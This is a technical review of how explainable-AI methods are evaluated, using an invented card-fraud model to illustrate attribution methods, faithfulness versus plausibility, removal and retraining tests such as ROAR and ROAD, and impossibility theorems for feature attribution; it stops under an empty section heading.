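# Evaluating explainable AI methods on complex, changing, real-world models

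## What explanation methods claim and how they are judged

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. The most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, pass their inputs through thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model gave its output by looking at those numbers directly. An explanation method takes such a model, and usually one input, and returns an explanation of the output. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different explanations for the same output. Researchers have therefore invented metrics, which are formulas or procedures that score some quality of an explanation. These metrics can also be wrong, and their errors are harder to notice than errors in a model's predictions.

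### One flagged payment

Card fraud makes a convenient example. Suppose a bank's model gives every card payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank holds any payment that scores above 0.6. The average payment scores 0.02. One night a payment of €480 to a foreign electronics shop, four minutes after the card's previous purchase, scores 0.91. (The payment and its numbers are invented.)

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Here it might give +0.41 to the short gap since the last purchase, +0.27 to the amount, +0.24 to the foreign shop and −0.03 to the age of the account, which counts slightly in the customer's favour. These numbers and the average score of 0.02 add up to 0.91. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is designed to produce numbers that add up in this way,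 though not every method does. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes a fast version of SHAP as close to a default choice for fraud models built from decision trees.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the model's decision. For example, the same payment would have scored 0.45 and gone through if it had come three hours after the previous one. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists what people usually want from a counterfactual. The change should flip the decision, be small, involve few features, and not alter anything that nobody can change, and the altered payment should resemble payments that occur in practice. These requirements often conflict, and the same payment usually has several counterfactuals; a lower amount might also have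 let this one through. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which sets out a scheme for choosing explanation methods, recommends SHAP for every scored payment and counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a cardholder disputes or an analyst reviews, since counterfactuals take longer to compute.

A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the method for photographs. It computed how fast a network's score for a class changes as each pixel changes, and drew the size of that number as brightness. A card's history can be drawn in a similar way, as a grid with a row for each payment and a column for each feature. *TimeSHAP* (2020) presents attributions of this kind, by event, by feature and by single cell, for a real bank's model of account takeover, in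 which a criminal gains control of a customer's account. On average, the event being scored accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for the other 59%. For the €480 payment, the brightest cell might be in the row for a €1 purchase four minutes earlier, which a list of the flagged payment's own features would miss.

### Where the numbers come from

Most attributions come from one of four types of method. Gradient methods, like that of Simonyan and colleagues, measure how steeply the output changes with a small change in each input value. Perturbation methods delete or replace parts of the input and record what happens to the output. Shapley-value methods, such as SHAP, use a formula from game theory. They add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the difference each one makes to the output. Local surrogate methods fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum,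 to the complex model's outputs on many altered copies of the input and present the simple model's weights as the explanation.

These procedures can give very different results even on a simple model. For example, a model might give a score of 0.9 to any payment that is foreign or made at night, and 0.1 to all others. A foreign payment made at night scores 0.9, and changing either feature alone leaves the score the same because the other is sufficient. A perturbation method that removes one feature at a time therefore gives both features zero. A Shapley method gives each feature 0.4, because whichever is added first raises the score by 0.8, and each comes first in half of the orders. A method that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient for the decision would return either "foreign" or "night".

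These answers are all arithmetically correct, but they address different questions. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes more generally that one prediction can have more than one correct explanation, depending on which question the user meant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices of this kind that users rarely see, chiefly how to define a feature's absence. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

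### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that many papers had treated as one. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what people expect, whether or not the model works that way.

An explanation can be accurate about a model but wrong about the world, most clearly when the model has learned a spurious cue. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the local surrogate method LIME, demonstrates this with a deliberately flawed classifier. The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of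 the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. When LIME was applied to a husky misclassified as a wolf, it highlighted the snow, which correctly identified what the classifier relied on even though snow does not make an animal a wolf. The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so being asked twice may account for part of the change.

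The bank could have the same problem. Suppose the system that recorded its past fraud cases rounded times to the minute, while its records of legitimate payments kept the seconds. The model may then learn that a time ending in ":00" means fraud. A faithful attribution would put most of the weight on the seconds, and an analyst might well conclude that the explanation software was broken. An attribution that put the weight on the amount and the foreign shop would seem right to the analyst but be false, and the bank would keep blocking customers whose payment times happened to end in ":00".

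Readers cannot tell from a surprising explanation alone whether the model, the explanation or their own expectation is wrong. In *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025), a small amount counted as evidence of fraud in the attribution for a flagged payment. This fits account takeovers that involve several small payments in quick succession, though it looks wrong to anyone who expects thieves to spend heavily. When an explanation seems odd, the model may be flawed and the explanation faithful, the model may be sound and the explanation false, both may have failed, or both may be fine and the reader's expectation mistaken.

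Agreement with experts has the same limit. In *TimeSHAP*, the bank's domain experts confirmed that the highlighted events and features fitted a familiar pattern of enrolment, login and transaction. This is good evidence that the explanations were plausible but rather weak evidence that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations at all, because people who understood the model well enough to assess an explanation would not need one. They worry that a judge, for example, could read a convincing but false explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take it for the model's real reasoning.

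### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Ribeiro and colleagues could call the snow explanation right because they had planted the cue and then checked, on new photographs, that the classifier followed it. Researchers call an answer known in this way the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that the term has two meanings when applied to explanations. It can refer to whatever produces the correct label. For the payment, that is its being made by somebody other than the cardholder, and the traces this leaves in the data. It can also refer to whatever the model uses to reach its output, which is the only meaning that concerns faithfulness. For the payment, that may be the seconds on a timestamp.

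Evaluations go wrong when they confuse what a model has learned with what it was expected to learn. A common design generates artificial data from a known formula, trains a model on the data, and marks an explanation as correct if its numbers resemble the formula's weights. But the model may not have learned the formula. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a small neural network whose learned behaviour does not agree with the importance scores built into its training data. A faithful explanation of that network would score worse because the network departs from the formula. The same problem arises when fraud analysts mark the suspicious fields of each payment and explanations are scored against their marks, because the marks record what the analysts think the model should use.

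Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead take their ground truth from the model. They generate data whose parts can be removed cleanly, remove one part at a time, and treat the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. Real data seldom allow this. To delete the amount from a payment, an evaluator has to put something in its place, and the result may be unlike any payment the model was trained on. The ground truth is also exact for only one definition of importance, the effect of removing a part on its own, and it doesn't establish that this is the right definition to use. Under this definition, both features in the toy rule above have zero importance for a payment that is both foreign and at night, so the Shapley answer of 0.4 each counts as an error.

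### Evaluation with people and without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they reproduce the real situation, and most later work uses the same names for these levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The bank's fraud analysts would work through their actual queue, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher would count the frauds they missed and the honest customers they blocked. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline. Such experiments are slow and expensive.

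Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. Participants might predict from a payment and its explanation whether the model will flag it, say what would have to change for the payment to pass, or pick the better of two explanations.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for an explanation's quality and involves no human participants. The formula might count the features in the explanation, or measure how far the fraud score falls when a program deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They left open which formulas suit which real applications. To find out, they proposed a large grid of real tasks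 against methods, but conceded that it would be expensive because each cell needs its own experiment in a real application. According to Stefanowski, functionally-grounded evaluation now dominates the literature.

Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from the model's behaviour, which in practice means from metrics, because success with real users is only evidence that the explanation is useful. For faithfulness, then, the levels are not a ranking in which formulas approximate what an experiment with analysts would show. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which software highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had no connection with how the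 model decided.

### Twelve qualities, forty-one groups of metrics

Faithfulness is only one thing a metric might measure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and listed twelve qualities of a good explanation, called the Co-12 properties. The table phrases each property as a question about the held payment.

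| Group | Quality | Question about the held payment |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Do the listed features really drive the score? |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the 0.91 do they account for? |
| Content | Consistency | Does the same payment get the same explanation every time? |
| Content | Continuity | Does a payment of €481 get nearly the same explanation? |
| Content | Contrastivity | Is it clear why the model flagged this payment instead of passing it? |
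| Content | Covariate complexity | Are the features ones that a person can understand? |
| Presentation | Compactness | Is the explanation short enough to take in? |
| Presentation | Composition | Does the format, such as a chart or a sentence, make it clear? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does it come with a measure of certainty? |
| User | Context | Does it suit the reader, whether analyst or customer? |
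| User | Coherence | Does it agree with what fraud experts already believe? |
| User | Controllability | Can the reader adjust it or ask for more? |

In this list, correctness means faithfulness and coherence means plausibility. Consistency and continuity both relate to stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input, the method's settings or the model changes slightly. No explanation is likely to do well on all twelve properties. For example, a complete account of a model with 300 input features cannot also be compact, and Nauta and colleagues say that completeness and compactness need to be balanced.

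Metrics now far outnumber the qualities they are meant to measure. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, January 2026) reviews metrics that don't require human participants, based on a literature search that closed a year before publication. It covers 362 publications that each proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorts the more than 400 resulting metrics into 41 groups. Faithfulness receives the most attention, with 18 groups addressing it directly and three more in part. The number of publications per group varies widely. Comparison with a ground-truth dataset has 119 references, the median group has five, and eight groups have only one.

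Dembinsky and colleagues also sorted the groups by how much a metric must interfere with the model or the data. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the input, and another 13 need to observe the model's outputs or internal activity. Seven change the input, and six change the model, for example by retraining it. Only two require data or models built so that the right explanation is known. A bank with a model already in service can compute the less intrusive metrics on its own payments, but it cannot easily rebuild its data so that the right explanation is known.

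Metrics within one of the 41 groups can also differ in ways that affect the score. The review's online catalogue, hosted by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists ten references for a group called unguided perturbation fidelity. Most metrics in this group alter the input and check whether the model's output changes as the attribution implies. Some alter all features at random, some set features to zero singly or in small groups, and some alter subsets of a fixed size. Some then compute a correlation and others a squared error. Setting features to zero can lead to a low score for a correct attribution. For example, setting "minutes since last purchase" to zero is supposed to remove the evidence of a four-minute gap, but zero minutes is the most suspicious gap possible, so the fraud score may well go up.

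Dembinsky and colleagues report that few metrics have a threshold for a good score, and that the field has no consensus on which metric to use when. Their review sorts the metrics without testing them. They also caution that having many metrics for a quality does not mean that anyone can measure it well.

Explanations are harder to check than predictions. A bank usually finds out whether a held payment was fraudulent, because the cardholder confirms or disputes it, but no later event reveals whether the explanation for holding it was right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare this to judging a program that sorts unlabelled data into clusters, where the evaluator has no outside answer to check against and must rely on internal properties of the result. The evaluation can then become circular. For example, a metric that deletes features one at a time tends to favour attributions produced the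 same way, so a high score shows little more than a shared assumption. Dembinsky and colleagues see a similar risk with counterfactuals, since many methods search for the smallest change that flips the decision and are then rated highly because the change is small.

Nobody knows how faithful an explanation truly is, so a faithfulness score is a proxy, and it should be trusted only as far as separate evidence shows that it tracks faithfulness. Researchers call the search for this evidence metric validation, or meta-evaluation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues summarise several such studies, which examined different sets of metrics and all found that many widely used metrics have limited reliability and behave erratically across experimental settings.

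## The theory of attribution and removal tests

Removal tests score the faithfulness of an explanation when nobody knows the correct one. They are based on the assumption that a feature matters to a model if removing it changes the output. That assumption fails even for very simple functions. With real models, an input with missing features may also be unlike anything the model was trained on. Researchers have proposed several fixes for these problems, and separate theorems establish limits on what an attribution can reveal about a model.

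### How a removal test works

An evaluator ranks the features by importance according to the explanation, replaces them in that order with some neutral value, records the model's output after each replacement, and computes the area under the curve of outputs. For the €480 payment, the attribution put the short gap since the last purchase first, then the amount, the foreign shop and the age of the account. Suppose the evaluator gives each feature in turn its value from a typical payment, and the fraud score goes from 0.91 to 0.55, 0.20, 0.04 and finally 0.02. These five numbers average 0.34. An explanation with the opposite ranking might produce 0.91, 0.93, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.02, which average 0.65. The original ranking wins because the score collapses sooner. (These numbers are invented too.)

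*RISE* (2018), which introduced an explanation method for image classifiers, called this the deletion score and paired it with an insertion score, which starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Write f for the model's output, x for the input, d for the number of features and Sₖ for the k features ranked highest. Let drop(x, S) be the input with the features in S replaced, and keep(x, S) the input with everything except S replaced. Taking the area as a simple average of the recorded outputs,

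deletion = average of f(drop(x, Sₖ)) over k = 0, 1, …, d

insertion = average of f(keep(x, Sₖ)) over k = 0, 1, …, d

A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good. Most studies replace every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%, so the "deletion scores" in two papers can be different quantities.

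*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, scores explanations that consist of a selected snippet of text, called a rationale. It needs only one removal for each score. For a rationale R,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(drop(x, R))

sufficiency = f(x) − f(keep(x, R))

A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should weaken the prediction. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because the rationale alone should support the prediction almost as well as the whole text does.

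All four scores use only the ranking or the selection and ignore the size of the attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed, tests the numbers themselves. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a perturbation, meaning the amount that the evaluator subtracts from each feature. Then

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )²

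The product φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and sums the results, giving the output change that the explanation predicts. The inner bracket is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, and the evaluator has to choose which perturbations to average over.

### Two features that do the same job

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, f = max(x₁, x₂), and we want to explain its output when both inputs are 1. The replacement value is 0. Replacing either input alone leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. This is the foreign-or-night rule from the fraud example in arithmetic form.

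As with that rule, replacing one input at a time gives both inputs 0, Shapley values give each input ½, and a search for one sufficient input gives 1 to the input it finds and 0 to the other. The metrics score these three explanations as follows.

| Metric | Better when | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | low | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Insertion | high | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
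| Infidelity, one input replaced at a time | low | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Infidelity, both inputs replaced together | low | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Infidelity, all three replacements equally likely | low | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Deletion and insertion cannot distinguish the explanations, because every ranking gives the outputs 1, 1, 0 during deletion and 0, 1, 1 during insertion. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how many inputs the rationale includes. A rationale with only x₁ scores 0 on both, which is perfect sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness this model allows. Adding x₂ raises comprehensiveness to 1 and leaves sufficiency at 0.

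Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations. If only one input is replaced at a time, 0 and 0 is best. If both inputs are always replaced together, any pair of numbers that adds up to 1 is best. If all three replacements are equally likely, ½ and ½ is the best of the three explanations in the table, but ⅓ and ⅓, which none of the three methods would return, has a lower infidelity of 1/9.

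Yeh and colleagues proved general versions of this. Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output, achieves the lowest possible infidelity when the perturbations are single-feature replacements. Shapley values achieve it when the perturbations are weighted according to the Shapley formula. In the two-input model, this weighting puts unlimited weight on replacing both inputs, which forces the attributions to add up to 1. Replacing either input alone doesn't change the output, so the single replacements then favour the most even split. The evaluator's choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

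Removal tests have trouble with redundant inputs, because the model can use one when another is missing. Real data contain many inputs that partly duplicate each other, such as neighbouring pixels or a payment's amount in two currencies. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting metrics and fills one in for the deletion score. The completed form lists highly correlated features as a known cause of failure, since the model may use a feature that the test has not yet replaced, in which case a good explanation scores badly.

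Features that matter only in combination cause the opposite problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from consumer credit. A US lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing them by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each feature in the interacting pair, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, correcting it would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but nothing in the notice would prompt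 the applicant to check it. Ranking features by the effect of replacing each one alone would fix this notice but fail in the either-or case, where it assigns no importance to either feature.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first for the same prediction. Their model is not pathological: it has four on-off inputs and an output that never falls as more inputs switch on. Three explanations score 0, 25.5 and 28 on infidelity, where the first is best; 19, 13 and 14 on sufficiency, where the second is best; and 14, 15 and 19 on comprehensiveness, where the third is best. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to match the model's behaviour, but a list of features alone does not specify whether the features are being claimed to be necessary, to be enough, or to each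 be worth a certain amount. On this view, the explanation's intended use should determine the choice of metric.

That argument is convincing for the two-input model, where the metrics disagree even though each is computed exactly. It does not cover disagreements that arise because a test measures its target badly.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A model can output almost anything when its input is unlike its training data, and removal tests routinely produce such inputs. If the output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the damaged input being unlike the training data, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that the evaluator sees only the combined effect. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

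Suppose the evaluator replaces the amount of the €480 payment with zero. No customer ever pays €0, so the model has no experience of it. A model made of decision trees will send the payment down the same branches as the smallest amounts it has seen, and these may include the €1 purchases that thieves use to test a stolen card. The fraud score could rise, and the test would then count the amount as evidence in the customer's favour. An average amount would be less odd taken alone, but the combination with the remaining features may still be one that never occurs. Image studies use black, grey, blurred or random pixels, and each leaves its own traces. (Inputs that mix text and images need a suitable replacement for each part.)

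Gipiškis and Kurasova report that deletion scores depend heavily on this choice. They describe how an explanation could exploit it by ranking first the features whose replacement makes the input look most unnatural. The model's confidence would then fall quickly for reasons unrelated to its original decision. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that a plain removal test sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth.

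*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays near it for the first few steps, whereas insertion starts from a black one. Deletion still ends at a blank image, so this advantage shrinks as the test proceeds. The paper also observes that sharply focused maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. Its own method leads on deletion, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendation.

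### Retraining and its leak

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test. The evaluator computes an explanation for every image in the dataset, replaces a set share of the pixels in each, starting with the highest ranked, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. Because the new model is trained on altered images, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. In a check on artificial data, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and the removals reached the informative ones. The procedure requires a lot of computation, and the paper repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each level of removal.

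The retrained model is also different from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which features matter to a particular trained model. For example, suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the bank's model uses only x₁. A faithful explanation ranks x₁ first. But when ROAR removes x₁, the retrained model learns to use x₂ and accuracy stays the same, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. The original ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

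A less obvious fault is that the shape of the removed region, known as the mask, can reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained model can still classify the pictures by the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the test gives a good explanation a low score.

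To see how much this matters on real images, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, giving it only the masks and no pixel values. With the masks from one explanation method it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full images. The paper separates the effects with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let info(A; B) be how much A reveals about B. Then

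info(x′; C) = info(x′; C | M) + info(M; C) − info(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets it to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. With a fixed replacement colour, anyone can recover the mask by looking for that colour, so the third term drops to zero and all the information in the mask's shape counts towards the score.

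Their correction, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the replacements hard to spot. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. They then ranked eight explanation methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

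Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found a bias that remains after the correction. Processing finished attribution maps without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved ROAR scores. The paper traces this to a bias towards blurry masks on three image datasets, and reports the same pattern in ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry redundant information. Missing pixels are easier to guess from their neighbours when they are scattered than when they form a solid patch, so a blurrier map removes more information with the same number of pixels.

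ROAD also has a narrow range because, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes, its filling method relies on the properties of images. A fraud model's list of features, for example, has no neighbours to average. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that many attributions are relative to a particular replacement value. If an attribution measures importance against a black image but the test fills the gaps with local colour, the mismatch can bias the score.

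### Fine-tuning on damaged inputs

Zheng and colleagues avoid both the leak and the repeated training. Their test, F-Fidelity, takes the existing model and continues its training for a while on inputs with random parts missing. The random masks have nothing to do with any explanation, so they carry no hint of the class, and one fine-tuned model serves for all the methods under comparison. During the test itself, the evaluator removes a random selection of the top-ranked features and never more than the share that was missing in fine-tuning. If fine-tuning hid up to a fraction β of the d features, and the explanation names s of them, the number removed is

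min(α·s, β·d)

where α is the fraction of the explanation that the evaluator wanted to remove.

To check the test, the researchers replaced growing portions of a reasonable explanation with noise, producing a series whose correct order they knew. They then measured how well each metric recovered that order, on a scale from 1 (the correct order) to −1 (the exact reverse), using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With explanations from a method called SmoothGrad-Squared and the most important pixels removed first, F-Fidelity scored 1.00, plain removal 0.68 and ROAR 0.66. With Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps from a network's later layers, F-Fidelity scored 0.60, plain removal −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, which means ROAR ranked the noisiest explanations near the top. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, F-Fidelity recovered the order perfectly for both explanation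 methods.

These results show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, but not that it can rank two different explanation methods. The test also scores the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may change which features the model uses. For example, a network that depended on x₁ alone would probably start using its copy x₂ once x₁ is sometimes missing.

One way round this is to deploy the fine-tuned model, so that the explained model and the tested model are the same. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa to handle missing words as part of its ordinary fine-tuning, and performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does something similar for image models, using training masks that do not depend on the image or its class. This approach helps a bank only if its model is not yet in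 service.

None of these repairs addresses redundancy. In the two-input model, the metrics disagree even though every altered input is ordinary and no mask leaks information.

### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a reader can reliably infer anything from an attribution about how the model behaves near the input. Their results apply to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, as the numbers for the €480 payment did. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which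 averages the model's gradient along the straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

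Now suppose that a reader wants to decide between two claims about the model, for example that the score rises with the amount and that it falls. The reader may use any rule at all, provided it looks only at the attribution. Specificity is the rule's chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is its chance of accepting the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

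specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ on both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the family has both. Suppose two models use only the amount, and both give a score of 0.5 at €480 and 0.2 at the reference amount of €20. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 in both models, even if the score rises just above €480 in one and falls in the other. Conversely, changing the score at €20 can give the attribution any value without altering the model's behaviour near €480. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features by letting the proof treat one feature in isolation.

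The theorem matters for metrics as well as methods. DFKI's catalogue includes several metrics that check whether attributions add up to the change in output. SHAP passes such a check by design, but the theorem shows that attributions can pass perfectly and still give no dependable information about local behaviour. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods which share the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so methods that agree may all be wrong.

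*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reaches a related limit by a different argument. It shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear model to the complex one, but differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. For example, occlusion uses copies of the input that differ by single features, while the Shapley method uses many combinations of missing features. In the two-input model, occlusion therefore scores the inputs 0 and 0, while the Shapley method scores them ½ and ½.

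Their no-free-lunch theorem states that an explanation which fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other. How badly depends on the distance between the complex model f and the family G of simple models:

distance(f, G) = smallest, over all g in G, of the largest error of g on any input

The proof takes the chosen explanation, finds the input where its error is largest, and builds a neighbourhood around that input. The error there is at least the distance, since the distance is the smallest worst-case error any simple model can have. This result is rather mild because the bad neighbourhood may be one nobody cares about, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues place the failure in the region the reader asked about.

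*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows how redundancy limits feature rankings, with a computer-checked proof written in Lean. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so no single ranking can be faithful to all of these models unless it leaves some features tied. Retraining the bank's fraud model on the same data could therefore reverse the order of two features even if both explanations are faithful.

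### Simpler models and direct questions

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes a rich family of models, so an obvious response is to use simpler ones. This works completely for linear models. Attributions describe them correctly, and the distance in the no-free-lunch theorem is zero, so that theorem does not rule out an explanation that fits everywhere.

Errors return even in models only slightly more complex than linear ones. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a single input x and a single random number a. Under mild conditions on the reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction in which the output is moving at least a quarter of the time. Limiting how steeply the model can change does not make these methods reliable. For the narrower question of whether the output is sensitive to a feature, the plain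 gradient is always correct in a small enough neighbourhood, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients still offer no guarantee.

Querying the model directly gets round the theorem altogether, because the reader no longer has to squeeze the model's behaviour into one number per feature. To find out whether a feature matters near x, the evaluator tries n random values of it and watches for a change in output larger than ε. Suppose the neighbourhood has radius δ and the output never changes faster than L per unit of input. The evaluator then never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability

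1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a neighbourhood of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues report needing roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

The guarantee also requires a known limit L on how steeply the model's score can change. A fraud model built from decision trees has no such limit, since its score jumps at every threshold. The bank could still run the queries and would probably learn a good deal, but it could miss a narrow jump between two tested values.

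Removal tests also query the model, so the impossibility theorem does not rule them out, but they can query it at unhelpful inputs. Replacing an amount of €480 with zero shows the model's output at zero, which may have little to do with whether €450 would have passed.

The theorems prove that bad cases exist within a family of models, but the particular model a bank trains may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each attribution method showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was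 near chance on images. The image result is harder to interpret because the tests treated single pixels as features, and people seldom read a saliency map one pixel at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues saw no way to tell in advance which method would work on a given task without strong knowledge of the data and the model. No theorem supplies that knowledge, so the error on any particular model has to be measured.

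## Tests against explanations known in advance

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained model, so some researchers build a model or dataset whose correct explanation they set in advance, then check whether an explanation method recovers it. These tests have exposed serious failures. However, the scores depend heavily on how the researchers define the correct explanation, and it is still largely unknown whether a method that does well on these tests will do well on a real model.

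### Four ways to plant an answer

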